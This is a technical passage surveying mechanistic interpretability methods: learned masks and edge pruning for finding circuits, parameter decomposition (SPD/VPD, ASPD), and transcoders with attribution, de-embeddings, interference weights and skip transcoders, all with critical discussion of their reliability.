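where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $m_i = 1$ means "replace unit $i$", and $b$ holds the replacement values. Training adjusts $m$ and $b$ to lower the ratio of the probability of the preferred verb to that of the alternative. If the ratio drops below 1, the model's preference has flipped.

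Replacing five units flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases. In a second task, switching between "he" and "she" after a profession such as "economist" required replacing 5.7 units on average and worked 95.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced units at every word instead of only at the subject, about 3.3 units were enough to flip nearly every example, but this disturbed the model's other predictions more. Hard Concrete gates took half an hour to train, compared with at least 3.6 hours for REINFORCE.

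De Cao and colleagues conclude that a few units handle each phenomenon and have no other discernible role. The small effect on other predictions supports the claim that they have no other role. It is less certain that only a few units are involved, because some of the learned values are as extreme as −1.00, the lowest value an LSTM unit can output. Forcing a handful of units to their limits might change the predicted verb form even if many others normally carry the same information.

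### Attention heads and connections

Voita and colleagues had gated attention heads even earlier, in 2019. De Cao and colleagues note that Voita's team used L0 regularization to prune the less important heads of a translation model, then worked out what the remaining heads did from their attention patterns.

But knowing which heads matter doesn't tell us how they pass information to each other. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore put the gates on connections. Edge Pruning splits the residual stream that a component reads into the separate outputs of earlier components, and gives each one a gate:

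$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]\Big).$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of component $j$, and $z_{ji}$ is the gate on its connection to component $i$. The replacement $\tilde{y}_j$ is what component $j$ outputs when the model runs on a slightly altered input. In one task, for example, the model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", and the altered input has different names. The connections that remain form a circuit, a small subnetwork that accounts for the model's behavior on the task.

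Using activations from a similar sentence keeps the inputs to each component realistic, but it also limits what the circuit explains. Both sentences require a name, so the components that detect this produce much the same signal in both, and the mask can remove their connections without hurting performance. The circuit explains how the model picks Juana over another name, but may leave out how it determines that a name is needed.

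On a varied version of this task in GPT-2 Small, the Edge Pruning circuit had a divergence of 0.25 from the full model with about 96.6% of connections removed. A greedy search that tests connections one by one took almost seven times as long and found a circuit with a divergence of 0.92. A gradient approximation took 21 seconds, but its circuit had a divergence of 3.47.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million connections. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", either from an instruction alone or after three worked examples.

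| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy | Full model's accuracy | Agreement with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

The agreement column is the better test of faithfulness. Although each circuit is nearly as accurate as the full model, it gives a different answer on around a tenth of the expressions. A thousand connections are also a lot to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues isolated one pair of heads that seems to link each operation with its operands, and left a full explanation to future work. (Researchers also use pruning to find circuits in weight-sparse transformers, which developers train with most weights set to zero.)

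### Learning the pieces as well as the gates

All these masks select from units the network already has. If a neuron responds to both citations and Korean text, a mask can keep or drop the neuron but can't separate the two responses. The same is true of a head with several functions or a connection that carries several signals.

In the toy model with three features in two dimensions, a mask over the two coordinates has to keep the first one whichever feature is present, because it responds to all three. But we can also write the model's matrix $W$, whose columns are the three feature directions, as a sum of three pieces,

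$$W = W_1 e_1^{T} + W_2 e_2^{T} + W_3 e_3^{T},$$

where $e_i^{T}$ reads off the strength of feature $i$. When only feature 1 is present, the second and third pieces contribute nothing, and we can remove either or both. Gates on these pieces would separate the features even though the coordinates mix them.

Parameter decomposition is the attempt to learn such pieces and their gates together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$. The vector $V_c$ sets the direction that a piece reads from, and $U_c$ the direction it writes to. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For each input, a small network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece. Training then multiplies the piece by

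$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ drawn uniformly from } [0, 1].$$

If $g_c = 1$, the piece stays whole. If $g_c = 0$, its multiplier can take any value between 0 and 1, and the output should stay the same. The training loss penalizes changes to the output, large importances, and any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

The random fractions help identify important pieces that an ordinary mask can miss. If two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions, removing both doesn't change the output, so an ordinary mask can classify both as irrelevant. Removing 70% of one and 20% of the other does change the output, so the method has to count them as important.

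The method recovered known answers in small models. In the toy model that stores five features as a pentagon, it started with 20 pieces and ended with five that matched the columns of $W$ almost exactly, while the other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. In another toy model, where 50 neurons compute 100 functions, it split the input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, each spread across many neurons. It treated the output matrix as a single block, whereas an earlier method from the same research program had split it into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure which was right, and came to favor the block.

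A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* objected that for any one matrix, the method can find only an exact basis or the whole linear map. The objection makes sense geometrically, because a piece does nothing when its feature is absent only if $V_c$ is perpendicular to every other feature. All the pieces can meet this condition only if the features are linearly independent, so a matrix with 768 inputs can isolate at most 768 features exactly. With more features, the pieces leak into each other's inputs. The method can tolerate leaks that later layers suppress, because it compares only the model's final outputs.

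### From toy models to language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, adds a term that discourages pieces from being active too often. It also trains against an adversary that searches for the most damaging fractions $r_c$. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 at each token position.

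Many of the pieces are easy to describe. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In the second layer, several attention heads attend to recent tokens. VPD traced much of this attention to one pair of pieces that spans the heads, so a mask over whole heads could not have isolated it. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated the recent-token attention in every head that had clearly shown it.

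Learned pieces can still be polysemantic. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along $V_c$ or against it. The decomposition is also lossy. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which was the model's loss about 12% of the way through training.

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but later results cast doubt on this. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four examples that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model succeeded 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

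Their own method, ASPD, scored 62%. It ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations and uses one learned number as both the feature's strength and the piece's gate. It trains each piece on the output of its own matrix instead of the whole model's output. Cao and colleagues used it on single matrices in models up to Qwen-3-8B. They dropped the VPD training terms that make pieces robust to independent removal, after finding they had mixed or negative effects. The odd-one-out test measures how coherent a piece's examples look, so a high score doesn't show that the piece is a separable part of the computation.

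### Different runs, different masks

If a mask shows how a network does a task, training it again from a different random seed should give roughly the same mask. De Cao and colleagues ran their every-word search for verb agreement 25 times. Three units appeared in every run, and three others appeared in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs.

The units identified as responsible for agreement also depended partly on how the researchers intervened. Earlier work had set units to zero one at a time and identified units 776 and 988 as important. The every-word search found unit 776 in every run and unit 988 in 44% of runs, along with units that the earlier work had missed. When the researchers intervened only at the subject, the search found neither unit, although the two searches had some units in common.

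Bhaskar and colleagues trained 12 masks for each of three tasks in GPT-2 Small. All the circuits for a task were about equally faithful, but any two typically had an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7 (the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one). Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share between two thirds and four fifths of their connections.

This makes the CodeLlama result harder to interpret. The two circuits share 653 connections, or 63% of those in the smaller circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses much the same mechanism with both prompts. By the measure they used for GPT-2, the overlap is 0.35. Some of the mismatch may come from the random seed rather than the prompt, but we can't tell how much without repeated runs on CodeLlama.

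Parameter decomposition has more freedom, since the pieces can differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each VPD piece to its closest counterpart in a run with another seed. The average cosine similarity (1 means identical direction) was about 0.5 for the reading and writing vectors taken separately, but only 0.28 for whole pieces. It was 0.01 for untrained pieces, so the runs do have something in common. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a piece that appears in one run is one of many valid descriptions of the network.

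### Controls

Choosing a mask is also a form of training, and it can produce abilities that the network didn't have. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues searched a randomly weighted image model. Without changing any weights, they found a subnetwork that matched a smaller, fully trained model on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark.

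The CodeLlama masks have more than enough capacity for this. A mask can choose 1,041 connections from 3.87 million in roughly $2^{13{,}800}$ ways, so in principle it could store the answers to all 3,840 true-or-false training questions more than three times over. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test data, which guards against memorization but doesn't rule out a mask that had assembled a new way of evaluating expressions, because such a mask would also pass the test.

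The most direct control is to train the same kind of mask on a random network. Cao, Sanh and Rush did this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), using masks instead of ordinary probes to look for linguistic properties. The masks scored higher than small neural-network probes on pretrained models and lower on random ones, so they were less prone to learning the task themselves. Bhaskar and colleagues report no such comparison for CodeLlama, but they tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered both circuits perfectly.

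Bhaskar and colleagues also removed each connection first from the circuit and then from the full GPT-2 model. Connections that mattered in the full model mattered in the circuit too. A few mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups that the mask had removed. They therefore recommend checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the model's output must stay the same when any combination of the components outside the mask is removed. Earlier methods remove all of those components at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the resulting masks would pass if only some were removed. Under the earlier test, one could invent a separate piece of weights for every training input, built only to reproduce the model's output on that input. Keeping the right piece each time would give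 perfect scores, even though the pieces could be made without looking inside the model. The stricter test rules this out because the leftover pieces would interfere.

VPD only partly meets this standard. The output's divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search over the supposedly unimportant pieces, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, because an adversary can add up tiny leaks in a way that no ordinary input would. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the removals people would realistically make, but they don't yet know how much that is.

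## Transcoders: a sparse stand-in for an MLP layer

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Unlike parameter decomposition, it does not break the layer's own weights into new units. Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders for circuit analysis, which here means tracing how features in early layers activate features in later ones. SAEs already provided readable features, but there was no good way to connect them across an MLP layer.

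### Why SAE features are hard to connect

Suppose an SAE feature after an MLP layer responds to Polish surnames, and we want to know which features before the layer switch it on. Let $e$ be the vector that the SAE uses to detect the surname feature. Neuron $k$ reads from the layer's input $x$ along a vector $u_k$ and writes to the output along $w_k$. Before the SAE applies its own ReLU, the surname feature's value is

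$$e \cdot \text{MLP}(x) + \text{constant} = \sum_k (e \cdot w_k)\,\sigma(u_k \cdot x + b_k) + \text{constant}.$$

An earlier feature adds some multiple of its direction to $x$, which shifts the input of every neuron. How much each shift changes the output of $\sigma$ depends on everything else in $x$.

Even with only two ReLU neurons, the earlier feature's effect on the surname feature can depend on which neurons are active. Suppose the earlier feature increases the inputs of neurons A and B equally, A raises the surname feature, and B lowers it by the same amount. The earlier feature then promotes the surname feature if only A is active, suppresses it if only B is active, and has no effect on it if both are active. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, and an SAE feature typically combines many of them.

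We can still measure the earlier feature's effect for a single input, for example by taking a gradient or by changing the feature and rerunning the model. But the effect may be the opposite for the next input. We could instead include all the neurons in the circuit, but that would make it too large to understand.

### Architecture and loss

A transcoder computes a list of feature activations $z(x)$ and uses them to predict the layer's output:

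$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, and the second is the same L1 penalty that SAEs use. The loss doesn't include the MLP's weights, so training needs only the layer's recorded inputs and outputs.

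The transcoder's two equations have the same form as an MLP layer with ReLU neurons, but the transcoder is wider and is trained with a sparsity penalty. Together, these differences are meant to give each feature a single role, where a neuron might have several.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input, so one trained on $\text{MLP}(x)$ can describe the layer's output but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder is trained to predict $\text{MLP}(x)$ from $x$, so it has to approximate the layer's computation.

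Each transcoder feature therefore has two vectors and a number:

- The encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, is the direction in the layer's input that the feature detects.
- The activation $z_i$ is how strongly it detects that direction on a given input, after adding a bias and applying ReLU.
- The decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the residual stream, multiplied by $z_i$.

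The transcoder is still nonlinear, because every feature has a ReLU. But a person only has to check whether one feature is on, instead of which of the MLP layer's 3,072 neurons are.

### From one feature to another

Take a feature $j$ in a later layer. Its encoder vector reads from the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier attention heads and MLP layers have added. If we replace each earlier MLP layer's output with its transcoder's prediction, this sum contains a term $z_i d_i$ for every earlier feature $i$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

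$$e_j \cdot x_{\text{mid}} \approx \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + \text{terms for the embedding, the attention heads and the biases}.$$

The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{input-dependent}} \; \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}}.$$

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so we can compute it once, without running the model on any text.

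For example, suppose the earlier feature has the decoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the later one has the encoder vector (1, 0, 0.5). The fixed weight between them is 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the earlier feature has an activation of 2.5, it contributes 2.5 × 1.0 = 2.5 to the later feature. The table adds some other inputs, and "Everything else" is the total from all remaining sources, including the later feature's bias.

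| Input | Earlier feature's activation | Fixed weight | Contribution | Everything else | Later feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The earlier feature's contribution varies from input to input, as does whether the later feature is active, but the weight stays at 1.0. On input C, the earlier feature contributes as much as on input A, but a larger negative contribution outweighs it. Because activations can't be negative, a positive weight means that the earlier feature never directly suppresses the later one. We couldn't conclude even this from the SAE and the two neurons.

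The earlier feature might also affect the later one indirectly. For example, it might activate a third feature in a layer between them, and this third feature might suppress the later one. That path goes through the third feature's ReLU, so we have to trace it separately.

### Attention heads

So far, both features are at the same token position. To follow information between positions, we need attention heads. A head computes a pattern of scores $A_{ts}$, which determine how much position $t$ takes from each position $s$, and it passes whatever it takes through a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ (short for "output" and "value"). The head's contribution from position $s$ to feature $j$ at position $t$ is

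$$A_{ts}\; e_j \cdot (W_{OV}\,x_s) = A_{ts}\,(W_{OV}^{T} e_j) \cdot x_s,$$

where $x_s$ is the residual vector that the head reads at position $s$. On the right-hand side, $W_{OV}^{T}e_j$ acts as an encoder vector for the earlier position. It is the direction at position $s$ that would activate feature $j$ at position $t$ if the head attended there. We can then take its dot product with decoder vectors, just as before.

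Suppose a head copies the first coordinate of the source vector into the third coordinate at the destination and drops the rest. Mapping the encoder vector (1, 0, 0.5) back through the head gives (0.5, 0, 0), whose dot product with the decoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.3. If the earlier feature has an activation of 2.5 and the attention score is 0.8, the contribution is 0.8 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The 0.3 is the input-invariant part, and the input-dependent part is now the product of the activation and the attention score.

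### Searching for a circuit

These formulas give the immediate causes of one feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues repeat the step to work backwards through the model on a given input:

1. Start with the feature to be explained, at a particular token position.
2. Compute the contribution of every earlier feature at that position, and of every attention head from every position it could draw on.
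3. Keep the few largest. Each one starts a path.
4. Treat the source at the end of each path as the new thing to explain. For a feature this means using its encoder vector, and for a head it means using $W_{OV}^{T}e_j$ at the position the head read from.
5. Extend the paths, discard all but the strongest, and repeat up to a chosen length.
6. Merge the paths into a single graph.

Sparsity keeps this manageable. For one feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, many layer 0 features could have affected it through fixed weights. On a particular input, most of them were inactive, and three were the main contributors.

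The search is greedy, meaning that it commits to whatever looks best at each step. A feature that acts through twenty weak paths may matter more than one that acts through a single strong path, yet the search can discard all twenty. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use essentially the same attribution but compute the whole graph for a prompt first and prune it afterwards. They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale the connections entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these strengths, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

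$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Many weak paths can then add up to a high score. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes, leaving a graph that explains 20% less of the model's behavior. Taking absolute values also means that two paths that cancel out count as if they reinforced each other.

### De-embeddings

The same dot product can measure how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate a feature through the direct path. Each token has an embedding, the vector that enters the residual stream at the start, and the token's score is the dot product of that embedding with the feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues call the scores for the whole vocabulary the feature's de-embedding.

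For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens came from surnames, especially Polish ones. So the weights alone suggested what the feature detects, before anyone looked at a sentence that activates it.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this approach with a method called WeightLens. It selects tokens whose de-embedding scores are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean for GPT-2 Small, or 4.5 for two newer models. It also finds earlier features with unusually large fixed weights and adds the tokens that describe them. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

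At least one token passed this check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, the share was lowest in the middle layers. Most features in layer 12 of Gemma responded to very specific patterns in the context, which no list of tokens can capture. WeightLens's descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those a language model wrote from text examples, though they tended to miss some of what activates a feature. The language model's descriptions were also poor for the features where WeightLens failed.

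A de-embedding can mislead even when a feature fires on a single kind of token. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a transcoder trained on a one-layer transformer, with a feature that fires strongly only on newlines in code. In the feature's de-embedding, the newline token has a weak positive weight that doesn't stand out from many others, and other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights. The feature gets its main signal through attention, from code such as "public" earlier in the text. Newlines and other whitespace receive this signal about equally, and the negative weights stop the other whitespace from activating the feature. The most negative weights were therefore the informative part of the de-embedding, but they made sense only when considered together with the attention heads.

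### What the derivation leaves out

The attribution formula is exact only under some simplifying assumptions, one of which is that attention patterns are fixed. We take the scores $A_{ts}$ as given from the model's run on the input, so the formula covers what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this limitation with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the resulting graph. They hypothesize that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which their graph doesn't show. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, extends these graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

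Normalization is another complication. Most transformers rescale the residual vector before each layer reads it, dividing by a measure of the vector's size. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this divisor as a constant. If it is 2 on one input and 4 on another, the contribution of 2.5 in the example becomes 1.25 on the first and about 0.63 on the second, even though the activation and the fixed weight are the same. The layer divides all direct contributions on a given input by the same number, so their ranking stays the same, but comparisons between inputs are affected. Treating the divisor as a constant also makes predictions about ablation less accurate, because removing a feature changes the divisor.

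The formula also leaves out the transcoder's error, $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$. If the error is (0.8, 0, 0.4), the later feature in the example receives 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 that doesn't come from any listed feature. Ameisen and colleagues add these errors to their graphs as separate nodes so that the contributions add up. An error node has no incoming connections, so tracing stops there. Their corrected graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, but they point out that the model may have used a different mechanism.

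### Interference weights

These three problems all concern contributions on a particular input. Fixed weights have a different problem because they may connect two features that are never active together. A weight of 1.0, or even 10, could therefore have no effect on what the model does on ordinary text.

Superposition makes such weights unavoidable. The toy model with three features in two dimensions, for example, computes $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx)$. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat models of this kind as small circuits whose task is to copy each feature to itself. The weights between the features are then the entries of

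$$W^{T}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Copying requires only the 1s. The −½ entries are harmless when one feature is present, but they halve the output when there are two. The model can't get rid of them, because a matrix that passes through two dimensions can't equal the three-by-three identity. Weights like these are called interference weights: useless or harmful side effects of squeezing features into too few dimensions.

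Interference weights are more than a minor nuisance because they are not always small. Olah and colleagues first trained a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random seeds. The useful weights agreed between the two runs, while the interference weights were unrelated. They then tried a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit than copying. In that model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

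Ameisen and colleagues found much the same problem in an 18-layer language model. They took a feature that promotes the names of games and listed its largest fixed weights. Many of the features on the list had no clear connection with games. To correct for this, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. If $V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$ is the fixed weight, the simpler version of the correction, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

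$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]\; z_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

The average runs over a large body of text. A weight of 1.0 between features that are never active together becomes zero. A weight of 0.2 becomes 0.005 if the two features are active together at one position in a hundred and the earlier feature's activation there is 2.5. A second version, TWERA, also counts positions more heavily when the later feature is strongly active. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the list by TWERA, the list kept a feature for ultimate frisbee and lost many of the unrelated features.

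This correction has drawbacks. Some extremely small weights rank near the top because their features are so often active together, so the ranking may reflect the statistics of the text more than the model's weights. The correction also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the correction shrinks a weight that matters. The corrected weights also depend on the choice of text, so they lose the appeal of fixed weights. Another option is to study a narrow task. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of the connections without any correction.

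Turner and colleagues showed an interference weight doing damage in a trained transformer, which the work described above had not done. Their one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effect is only about a thousandth as large as that of the most influential weights from "IN", because other paths usually outweigh it.

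The transcoder features' largest weights don't always match the text the features respond to. One feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Another responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights point to pieces of Chinese characters. A large fixed weight can therefore suggest what a feature does, but it needs checking against what the model does on real text.

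Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order of how little they affected the output. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), from about 3.3. This still left about 100 million weights, because writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs had expanded the model to 331 million. The rest are not all interference, since 47.6% of the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average, if only slightly. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would help much and think it more promising to look for a better set of units than the tokens and transcoder features they used.

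## What transcoders have shown, and their later forms

A circuit built from transcoders is only useful if people can interpret the features and the transcoders don't distort the model too much. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs, the obvious standard, on both criteria before tracing any circuits.

### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

The researchers picked 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. This SAE reconstructed the MLP layer's input, so both sets of features detected directions in the same space. They shuffled the features, looked at the text that activated each one most strongly, and recorded whether they saw a pattern. They didn't check which features came from where until the end.

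| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance, so we can conclude only that the transcoder and the SAE are about equally interpretable. The kinds of features differed more. Of the SAE's 38 interpretable features, 16 seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's 41. The other 22 SAE features and 35 transcoder features seemed to depend on context.

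To measure faithfulness, the researchers swapped transcoders and SAEs trained to reconstruct the MLP layer's output into GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, one layer at a time, and recorded the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. For a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. This is a little surprising, because an SAE receives as input the vector it has to reproduce.

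The comparison may have favored transcoders, however. Dunefsky and colleagues had limited computing power, so they searched for a good learning rate on transcoders and reused it for SAEs. They tuned the sparsity penalty separately for each, but they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

### Identifying a feature without reading any text

If we read the text that activates a feature before tracing its circuit, we may notice only the parts of the circuit that fit what we've read. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran blind case studies on randomly chosen features in GPT-2 Small. They could compute activations, circuits and de-embeddings, but refer to prompts and tokens only by number.

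One of these studies concerned feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder. The researchers took an input on which it fired strongly at token 37 and traced the contributions backwards:

1. At token 37 itself, two layer 0 features contributed strongly. Their de-embeddings pointed to variants of the semicolon.
2. Through attention heads, the feature also drew on token 36, where a layer 0 feature had top tokens such as 1973, 1971 and 1967.
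3. At token 35, the source was a layer 6 feature. Its largest fixed weights from layer 0 came from one feature for Eastern European surnames and another for English surnames.
4. At token 31, the source was a feature for an opening parenthesis.

The text seemed to contain a parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order, so the researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations. A second input fit this guess, since a feature whose top tokens included "Retrieved" and "Springer" contributed there. When the researchers finally looked at the text, they found that token 37 was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

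This study was only partly blind, because layer 0 features tend to respond to single tokens, and anyone who knows which ones are active can reconstruct much of the prompt. For six of the case studies, the researchers therefore also ruled out using any information about which layer 0 features were active on an input. They describe the work as a few qualitative examples and say that more systematic tests would strengthen the case.

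### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number greater than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this, and studied its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues later traced the circuit with transcoders and arrived at the same layer, which received information about the year through an attention head in layer 9.

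They then ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and ranked the layer 10 features by how much their activations varied. For the top three, they compared the years that activate each feature with the years it promotes as the next token. The features respond most to years in a certain range, promote the years after it, and suppress the years before it. A few such features, covering different ranges, would be enough to do the task approximately.

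To see how many transcoder features were needed, the researchers kept only the top *k* and set the rest to zero. They did the same with the layer's neurons, and in both cases measured how strongly the model favored valid years over invalid ones. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, but it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

But performance dropped sharply when Dunefsky and colleagues added the 24th feature. They suggest this might be because the feature promotes all the two-digit endings about equally. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since adding the same amount to every ending's score wouldn't change the odds between them. They also plotted the results without this feature. The plot helps show what the other features do, but it's weaker evidence for transcoders because they removed the feature after seeing that it hurt performance. Even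 the full transcoder performed worse than the original layer.

### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with few active features has trouble imitating even a simple layer. Suppose an MLP layer halves its input and also adds a fixed vector whenever it detects a surname. The transcoder needs only one feature to add the surname vector, but the halving affects every direction in the input, so a sparse set of features can only approximate it.

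Real MLP layers have a similar problem. As long as the same ReLU neurons stay active, the layer's output is a linear function of its input, and this function can vary along hundreds of directions. A transcoder with 32 active features can vary along at most 32. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path that bypasses the features:

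$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity directly and removes the need for an L1 penalty. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can do the halving, leaving the features to represent what a single linear map can't.

To score interpretability, Paulo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description of each feature from 40 examples. The same model then used the description in two tests on new examples. In the "detection" test, it predicted whether the feature fires on a passage, and in the "fuzzing" test, whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Half of the examples activated the feature, so guessing would score about 50%.

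| Model | Active features | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Loss rise: SAE | Loss rise: transcoder | Loss rise: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
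| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs by 3.8 to 13.9 points on detection. Most of the gain in interpretability seems to come from using a transcoder, since the plain version scores nearly as high on Pythia-160M. The skip transcoder's linear path lowers the loss.

The plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did, which conflicts with the 2024 results. They also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, although more features should help, so at least one of these transcoders may have trained poorly. Feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs, did not clearly improve. In absorption, for example, a feature for words starting with L fails to fire on "lion" because a more specific "lion" feature fires instead.

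The skip connection lowers the loss, but it also moves some of the layer's computation into a dense matrix that no one has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of this matrix to future work. They expect skip transcoders to be good for circuits but didn't test this. Tracing should still be possible, because we can multiply a feature's decoder vector by $W_{\text{skip}}$ and include the result in its fixed weights, but the linear path gives every feature an extra route to later ones.

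### Cross-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders often produce long chains of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. If one layer's transcoder lacks a Copenhagen feature, the trace ends there.

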